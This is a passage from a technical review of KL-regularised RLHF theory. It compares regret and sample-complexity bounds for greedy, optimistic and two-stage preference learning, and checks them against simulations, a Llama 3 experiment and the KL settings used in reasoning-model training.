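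The logarithmic regret counts only the policy that produces the learner's own response. If both responses go to real users, the reference policy supplies one of the two in every round, and its gap never shrinks. In the running example that gap is 0.024, which adds up to 240 over 10,000 rounds.

In the offline setting, Wu and colleagues fit the reward once and output its Gibbs policy, without pessimism. They need at least

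6η · e^(2η+1) · C · log(N_R/δ)/ε

comparisons, where C measures how well the dataset covers pairs from the reference policy. C is 1 if the reference policy produced both responses in every pair. For such data the variance again saves a factor of e^η, because Var_f(Δ) is at most e^η · Var_ref(Δ), and the order becomes ηe^η · log N_R/ε, as for a single batch of ratings. Wu and colleagues describe their condition as single-policy coverage, but the policy that the data must cover is the reference policy, and the exponential pays for the step from there to the optimum.

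Wang and colleagues also give an optimistic algorithm, BT-UCB, whose regret is of the order of the smaller of ηd_BT and √(d_BT · T), up to logarithmic factors. The regret does not grow exponentially in η, but it again depends on the eluder dimension.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) goes further and proves that the regret of greedy online RLHF can stay bounded however long it runs. The proof relies on conditions that keep any positive regret above a fixed constant, so a learner has no further regret once its estimates are close enough. In the problems used to prove the logarithmic lower bound, by contrast, rewards vary continuously and regret can be arbitrarily small without being zero.

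### Preferences without rewards

The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent circular preferences, such as judges who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80% of the time. A general preference model can, because it specifies only P⋆(x, a₁, a₂), the probability that a₁ beats a₂. In the resulting game between two policies, one maximises and the other minimises

J(π₁, π₂) = E[P⋆(π₁ beats π₂)] − (1/η) · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + (1/η) · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

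The target is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither side gains by deviating. This game has exactly one, and both players use the same policy π⋆, which satisfies

π⋆(a) proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(η · P⋆(a beats π⋆)).

The equilibrium is a Gibbs policy whose reward for each response is that response's win rate against the policy itself. In the cycle above, a uniform reference policy is already the equilibrium. If the reference policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each, the equilibrium at η = 5 is 42.8% A, 22.6% B and 34.6% C. C gains probability because it beats A, the most common response, and B loses probability because A beats it.

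A policy's gap is now its shortfall against its worst opponent. The squared-error bound still applies, and the reason takes only a few lines. Let π̂ be the equilibrium for the estimated preferences P̂, and let π̃ be the opponent's best reply to π̂ under the true preferences. Both are Gibbs policies against the same opponent π̂. The reward for π̂ is the estimated win rate against π̂, and the reward for π̃ is the true one. The game is symmetric, so the gap of π̂ equals what it would lose in an ordinary regularised bandit whose true reward is the win rate against π̂. Hence

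gap = (1/η) · KL(π̂ ‖ π̃) = (η/2) · Var_f(Δ),

where Δ is now the error in the win rate against π̂ and f lies between the estimated and true win rates. The errors are in win probability, so no e^B appears. In return, the objective hardly distinguishes a response that wins 99.3% of the time from one that wins 99.995%, although a Bradley-Terry reward would put them 5 apart.

Wu and colleagues proved the first logarithmic regret bound and the first 1/ε offline bound for this setting, again with greedy sampling. Their bounds contain very large exponential factors because the proof controls the mismatch between π̂ and the best reply less directly. Wang and colleagues make these factors much smaller by bounding the KL divergence between the two policies. In the table, d_GP is the eluder dimension of the preference class, and every bound also contains the logarithm of the size of that class.

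| Method | Regret | Factor in η at η = 1 | Factor in η at η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, Wu and colleagues | (ηe^(3η) + η³e^(9η)) · d_GP | 8,100 | 14 trillion |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues | ηe^η · d_GP | 2.7 | 60 |
| Greedy, Wang and colleagues, without d_GP | ηe^(3η) · log T | 20 | 24,000 |
| Optimistic (GP-UCB), Wang and colleagues | η · d_GP | 1 | 3 |

The two newer greedy bounds differ because of the opponent, the policy that generates the other response in each pair. Replacing f's policy with the reference policy introduces a factor of e^η. If the analysis uses only the current round's pairs, the other response already comes from π̂, and the eluder dimension bounds the total error. Avoiding the eluder dimension requires using pairs from all past rounds, where the opponents were different policies, and this adds a further factor of e^(2η).

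In *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) avoid exponential dependence on η without a bonus and for a much wider range of penalties. In their model, each response has a known vector φ of d features, and the probability that response 1 beats response 2 is a fixed link function, such as the sigmoid, of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂. The matrix Θ is unknown and skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses flips the sign of φ₁ᵀΘφ₂. Two features are enough to represent the cycle above, with A, B and C placed at equal distances around a circle.

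Their proof uses only the strong convexity of the penalty, which means that the penalty curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, and not the formula for the Gibbs policy. Strong convexity limits how far the opponent's best reply can be from π̂ when the gap X is small. If e is the estimation error, this gives X ≤ √(ηX) · e + e², up to constants, and solving for X gives a gap of order (η + 1) · e². The error is an average over the learner's own responses, so the proof doesn't have to change from one policy to another, which is the step that produced exp(η) above.

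Greedy sampling then has regret of order ηd⁴ · (log T)²/C_min, up to further logarithms, where C_min measures how well the available responses cover the feature space. This bound avoids the exponential in η, but it requires the coverage assumption and grows with the fourth power of d. The analysis still depends on the smallest slope of the link function, so the dependence on κ returns for a sigmoid with a wide range of inputs.

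## Do experiments and training practice bear the theory out?

The experiments published alongside these theorems agree with some of the predicted differences between methods. None measures how fast the suboptimality gap shrinks as samples accumulate, so only the proofs still support the 1/ε rate. Language-model training also departs from the theorems' assumptions, most clearly when recent recipes use a very weak KL penalty or none, as some do.

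### What the simulations tested

Testing the rate would be easy in a simulation, because the experimenter knows the true rewards and can compute the gap exactly. Ten times as many samples make the gap ten times smaller if it falls like 1/n, but only about three times smaller if it falls like 1/√n. Regret offers a similar test, because between 1,000 and 4,000 rounds √T doubles while log T rises by only a fifth. The three simulation studies below present their results as curves and report no fitted slope.

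Zhao and colleagues tested TMPS on random prompts with five possible responses. Each prompt was a vector of ten features, each response had its own ten weights, and the reward was the weighted sum. The reference policy picked all five responses equally often. TMPS collected two equal batches, and the baseline drew the same total number of samples from the reference policy alone. They repeated every trial ten times. With comparisons as feedback, TMPS ended with a much smaller gap than the baseline. The number of samples needed also changed markedly with η, although Zhao and colleagues did not check whether it grew in proportion to η.

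This setting barely tests the coverage term. It has 50 unknown weights, and for ratings D² is also 50, the smallest value any reference policy can achieve with that many weights. Two stages should help most when the reference policy rarely gives a good response, and here no response is rare. Part of the advantage may instead come from more informative comparisons. Two random responses to a prompt typically differ in reward by about 2.2, so a judge prefers the better one about 90% of the time, and the outcome carries only about a third as much information as a comparison between equally good responses. The intermediate policy favours good responses, so it tends to produce pairs that are closer in reward.

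Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on ratings, using three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of η from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had much lower regret at small and moderate η, but KL-UCB had lower regret at large η.

The direction of this result matches the theory, but the bounds are a poor guide to where the methods cross over. With nine prompt-response pairs, the eluder dimension over 5,000 rounds is at most about 62 (taking λ = 1). If constants are ignored, the bounds then favour greedy sampling only up to η of about 1. Greedy sampling stayed ahead into the moderate values, which suggests that the factor e^(2η) is far too pessimistic for this problem. Five of the ten values of η lie above √(T/K), which is about 41. Ji and colleagues found that a single-prompt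 problem behaves like an ordinary bandit above this threshold, so KL-UCB's advantage there is the usual benefit of exploration.

Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on preference comparisons, using six responses and η = 1. In their Bradley-Terry model, which had 25 unknown weights, the optimistic method added an uncertainty bonus with a weight of 0.3 or 0.5. In their general preference model, which had 125 unknown weights, it drew one or three candidates from the current policy and used the best as the opponent. With one candidate, this method differs from greedy sampling only in where the second response comes from. Regret grew at a similar pace under all the methods, and greedy sampling ended with slightly higher regret.

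At small η, greedy sampling was well ahead in one study and slightly behind in the other. The studies used different feedback, and the size of the bonus may also have mattered. For a problem the size of Wang and colleagues' (with δ = 0.05), the KL-UCB theorem requires a bonus weight of about 14.5, roughly thirty times the larger of the two weights that Wu and colleagues set by hand. An optimistic learner with a small bonus can do well in practice without the theorem's guarantee. At η = 1 the factor e^η is only 2.7, so this simulation could not have shown exponential growth in η.

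### A language-model experiment

Chen and colleagues tested SE-POPO on a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They trained the model for three rounds, using another reward model in place of human judges. They compared SE-POPO with direct preference optimisation (DPO), repeated each round without an exploration bonus, and with XPO, which adds a bonus based on rewards. SE-POPO's bonus is based on win rates instead. The first three columns of results come from held-out prompts, judged by the same reward model as in training. The last column comes from the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for answer length.

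| Method | Win rate, round 1 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 3 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 62.40% | 72.37% | −2.33 | 36.10% |
| XPO | 62.58% | 73.01% | −2.09 | 38.23% |
| SE-POPO | 62.54% | 73.33% | −2.03 | 40.12% |

After the third round SE-POPO led on every measure in the table, but its win rate on the held-out prompts was less than one percentage point above DPO's, and the results have no margins of error. Its larger lead on AlpacaEval deserves less weight because Chen and colleagues chose the strength of the exploration bonus by its performance on AlpacaEval, and DPO has no such setting to tune. They also set the bonus to zero in the third round for both XPO and SE-POPO, so any advantage from the bonus after that round comes from the first two.

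The experiment ran a different algorithm from the one in the theorem. The theorem's algorithm draws the second response from a sampler that stays fixed for a whole interval, whereas the experiment drew both responses from the current model, which also became the new reference policy after each round. The experiment could not measure a suboptimality gap because nobody knows the optimal policy for a real language model, and three rounds are too few to establish a rate.

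Training for more rounds made far more difference than adding the bonus. DPO's win rate rose by ten points between the first round and the third. This is encouraging for methods that collect data from updated policies, but the later models had also trained on more data. Isolating the benefit of fresh responses would require training another model on the same number of comparisons, using only responses from the starting model.

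A separate test comes closer to isolating it. Chen and colleagues trained with DPO on pairs of responses, drawing either both from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the policy trained the first way beat the starting model 91.2% of the time, and the policy trained on mixed pairs beat it 89.4% of the time. The average rewards differed more, although the printed third-round values (−2.63 and −0.02) seem to be swapped. According to the accompanying text, rewards changed little with mixed pairs, which fits only if −0.02 belongs to the pairs from the current policy. If so, the result supports their warning about weak opponents. When one side wins 89.4% of comparisons, each comparison carries on average at most 38% of the information of an even match.

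### How large is η in training?

The SE-POPO experiment used a KL coefficient of 0.1, which corresponds to η = 10. Reasoning models can have a much weaker penalty. DeepSeek-AI's 2025 report on its model R1 gives a coefficient of 0.001, nominally η = 1,000, for R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning on example answers. The training method also divides rewards by their standard deviation among the answers to a question. This at least doubles the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, which makes the penalty relatively weaker still.

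Suppose a model answers a mathematics question correctly once in 64 attempts and the reward depends only on whether the answer is right. Then D² is 64. The table gives the resulting bounds, leaving out constants and log N_R.

| KL coefficient | η | e^η | e^(2η) | η²D² | Fast rate applies below ε = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 64 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 6,400 | 0.1 |
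| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^434 | 4 × 10^868 | 64 million | 0.001 |

At η = 10 the fast rate applies at useful accuracies, but the guarantee for greedy sampling is already too large to use as a sample budget. At η = 1,000 both exponential bounds are meaningless, and the fast rate applies only to target gaps below 0.001, which is a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy when rewards are right-or-wrong. For larger target gaps, the minimum number of samples has the same order as without a penalty.

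These conversions assume rewards between 0 and 1. If rewards span a wider range B, the exponent becomes ηB. In the SE-POPO experiment, the average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts rose from −5.68 after the first round to 0.61 after the third, so individual rewards must span at least 6.3. If those scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale, ηB is at least 63 and e^(ηB) is at least about 2 × 10^27.

Replacing the reference policy during training weakens the penalty again. Each Gibbs step multiplies the current reference probabilities by exp(ηR), so three exact steps with the same reward give

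π_ref · exp(3ηR),

where π_ref is the original reference. Three rounds at η = 10 therefore aim at the policy for η = 30. DeepSeek-AI replaced R1-Zero's reference with the latest policy every 400 training steps. The bounds for a fixed reference still apply within one period, but they don't describe the whole run.

Some training recipes omit the KL penalty. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, drops it because a model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The objective is then raw reward, and the number of samples needed in the worst case again scales as 1/ε². Limiting the size of each update doesn't restore the fast rate, which comes from having the penalty in the objective. TRPO and PPO, two popular algorithms that Zhao and colleagues mention, use a KL divergence to keep each new policy close to the previous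 one. This steadies training but doesn't change the optimal policy.

### The cost of sampling the Gibbs policy

Rejection sampling can supply the exact Gibbs samples that the theorems assume. The learner draws a response a from the reference policy, keeps it with probability exp(η(R̂(a) − R_max)), where R_max is the highest estimated reward for that prompt, and otherwise tries again. The average number of attempts per kept response is

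exp(ηR_max)/Z,

which is also the largest ratio between the Gibbs policy and the reference policy. If the estimate is correct, this is the coverage coefficient C⋆ for that prompt. Poor coverage therefore costs computing time as well as human judgements. In the mathematics example with η = 10, the learner needs about 64 attempts for each response it keeps.

That calculation assumes the learner knows R_max. If it knows only that rewards never exceed 1, it has to use 1 in place of R_max. In the running example (rewards of 0 and 0.2, η = 5), this raises the average number of attempts from 1.5 to 80.

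Developers usually adjust the model's weights by gradient steps instead, which only approximates the Gibbs policy. Even with a perfect reward estimate, an approximate policy π̃ has a gap of (1/η) · KL(π̃ ‖ π⋆). To keep this gap below ε = 0.001 when η = 10, the divergence must stay below 0.01 over the whole response. For a response of 500 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), that is an average of 0.00002 per token. More ratings won't reduce this error, so at such accuracies the optimiser may well be the limit rather than the data.

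The full objective used by Chen and colleagues requires sampling new responses from the model during optimisation, which was extremely slow on their four A100 processors. Reweighting old responses instead gave very poor results because the weights were unstable. They therefore removed the term that required new samples and proved that this changes the exploration bonus by at most (β/2) · KL, where β is the KL coefficient and the divergence is from the highest-reward policy to the reference model. The bonus lies between 0 and 1, so at β = 0.1 the bound is informative only if the divergence is below 20. For that, the reference model would have to give the single best response a probability above about 2 × 10^−9, which is unlikely for a long answer.

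### When the true reward lies outside the class

No reward model represents human judgement exactly. Hong and colleagues measure the mismatch by ζ, the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the best function in the learner's class. For an optimistic learner like KL-UCB, they prove regret of order η · (d_R · log(N_R T/δ) + Tζ²). Dividing by T gives an average gap of order

η · d_R · log(N_R T/δ)/T + ηζ².

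The familiar first term shrinks as ratings accumulate. The second is a floor, which for η = 10 is 0.001 when ζ = 0.01 and 0.025 when ζ = 0.05. The 1/ε rate therefore holds until ε reaches about ηζ², after which the developer needs a better reward class rather than more ratings.

This floor overstates the loss when regularisation is weak. If a reward function is within ζ of the true reward everywhere, a policy that is optimal for it loses at most 2ζ, whatever η is. At η = 1,000 and ζ = 0.01, this bound is 0.02, while the squared term gives 0.1. The squared term gives the smaller bound only when η is below about 2/ζ.

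The theorem also requires the learner to know ζ, because the bonus includes it. If ζ is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running the algorithm with a range of guesses under a procedure that selects among them. Since ζ is a maximum, one strange response that the reward model badly misjudges is enough to make it large, even if nobody would ever see that response.

A KL penalty doesn't always keep such a response rare. Suppose the reference policy gives some useless response once in a million attempts, and the reward model scores it 2 points above everything else. At η = 10 the Gibbs policy multiplies the odds of that response by e^20, or about 485 million, so it gives the response more than 99% of the time. Hong and colleagues note that KL regularisation can fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. They leave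 open both that case and the extension to comparisons.

Their theorem also does not cover TMPS. The proof for TMPS requires a reward estimate within 1/η of the true reward at every response. If ζ exceeds 1/η, no function in the class is that accurate, however much first-stage data is collected. The limit is 0.1 for η = 10 and 0.001 for η = 1,000, and no model of human judgement seems able to stay within 0.001 of the truth at every response.

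### Does the reference policy cover good responses?

The evidence on coverage is more favourable, though it concerns the less demanding kind. Zhao and colleagues cite the success of best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n responses, and work in which the starting model solves most mathematics problems when it gets several attempts. A best-of-n policy never gives a response more than n times as often as the reference policy does, so if it competes with full reinforcement learning at n = 64, some good policy has a coverage coefficient of at most 64.

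That is far below the worst case of 22,000 at η = 10, and it suggests that methods such as KL-PCB, which need coverage only of the optimal policy, may have a manageable coverage factor. But best-of-n sampling shows only that a good policy can be reached, and that policy may not be the regularised optimum. It also does not measure D², which a single rare and useless response can make very large. The average over a benchmark can hide prompts with no good response, and the reference-policy data provides little useful information on those prompts.

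### Collecting preferences in a few rounds

Zhao and colleagues argue that TMPS is practical because it is expensive to collect human feedback while a model is changing. The first stage is ordinary RLHF, and the second adds only one more batch of judgements. Xiong and colleagues describe Claude and LLaMA2 as using more rounds of collection, held weekly.

The theory supports the practice of collecting new judgements on the updated model's responses, which removes the coverage coefficient from the 1/ε term when D² is finite. It also supports keeping old data in the training mixture, as the LLaMA2 team did, since the final fit in TMPS also uses the first batch. However, the theorem covers only a first batch of responses drawn from the reference policy, and the LLaMA2 team's early data consisted of open-source comparisons.

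The TMPS theorem gives no reason to run a new round every week, because once the intermediate policy is close enough to the optimum, further updates can improve the constant but not the order of the bound. The analysis of SE-POPO gives a better reason for extra rounds, since it uses about B of them to keep the compared responses close in quality, although its target is raw reward. Both analyses assume that the prompt distribution and the true reward stay fixed, so laboratories may also have reasons that neither covers, such as new kinds of prompt or changes in what they ask labellers to reward.

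The theorem is least useful for deciding how to divide a labelling budget. In the mathematics example with η = 10, the first batch is of order 6,400 and the second of order 10/ε, both multiplied by log N_R. For ε = 0.01 the second is 1,000, so most of the judgements would be of responses sampled from the reference policy. The second batch is larger only when ε is below about 0.0016, or below 0.025 if D² is 4. A developer would therefore need to know D² to divide the budget, and Zhao and colleagues give no way to estimate it for a language model.
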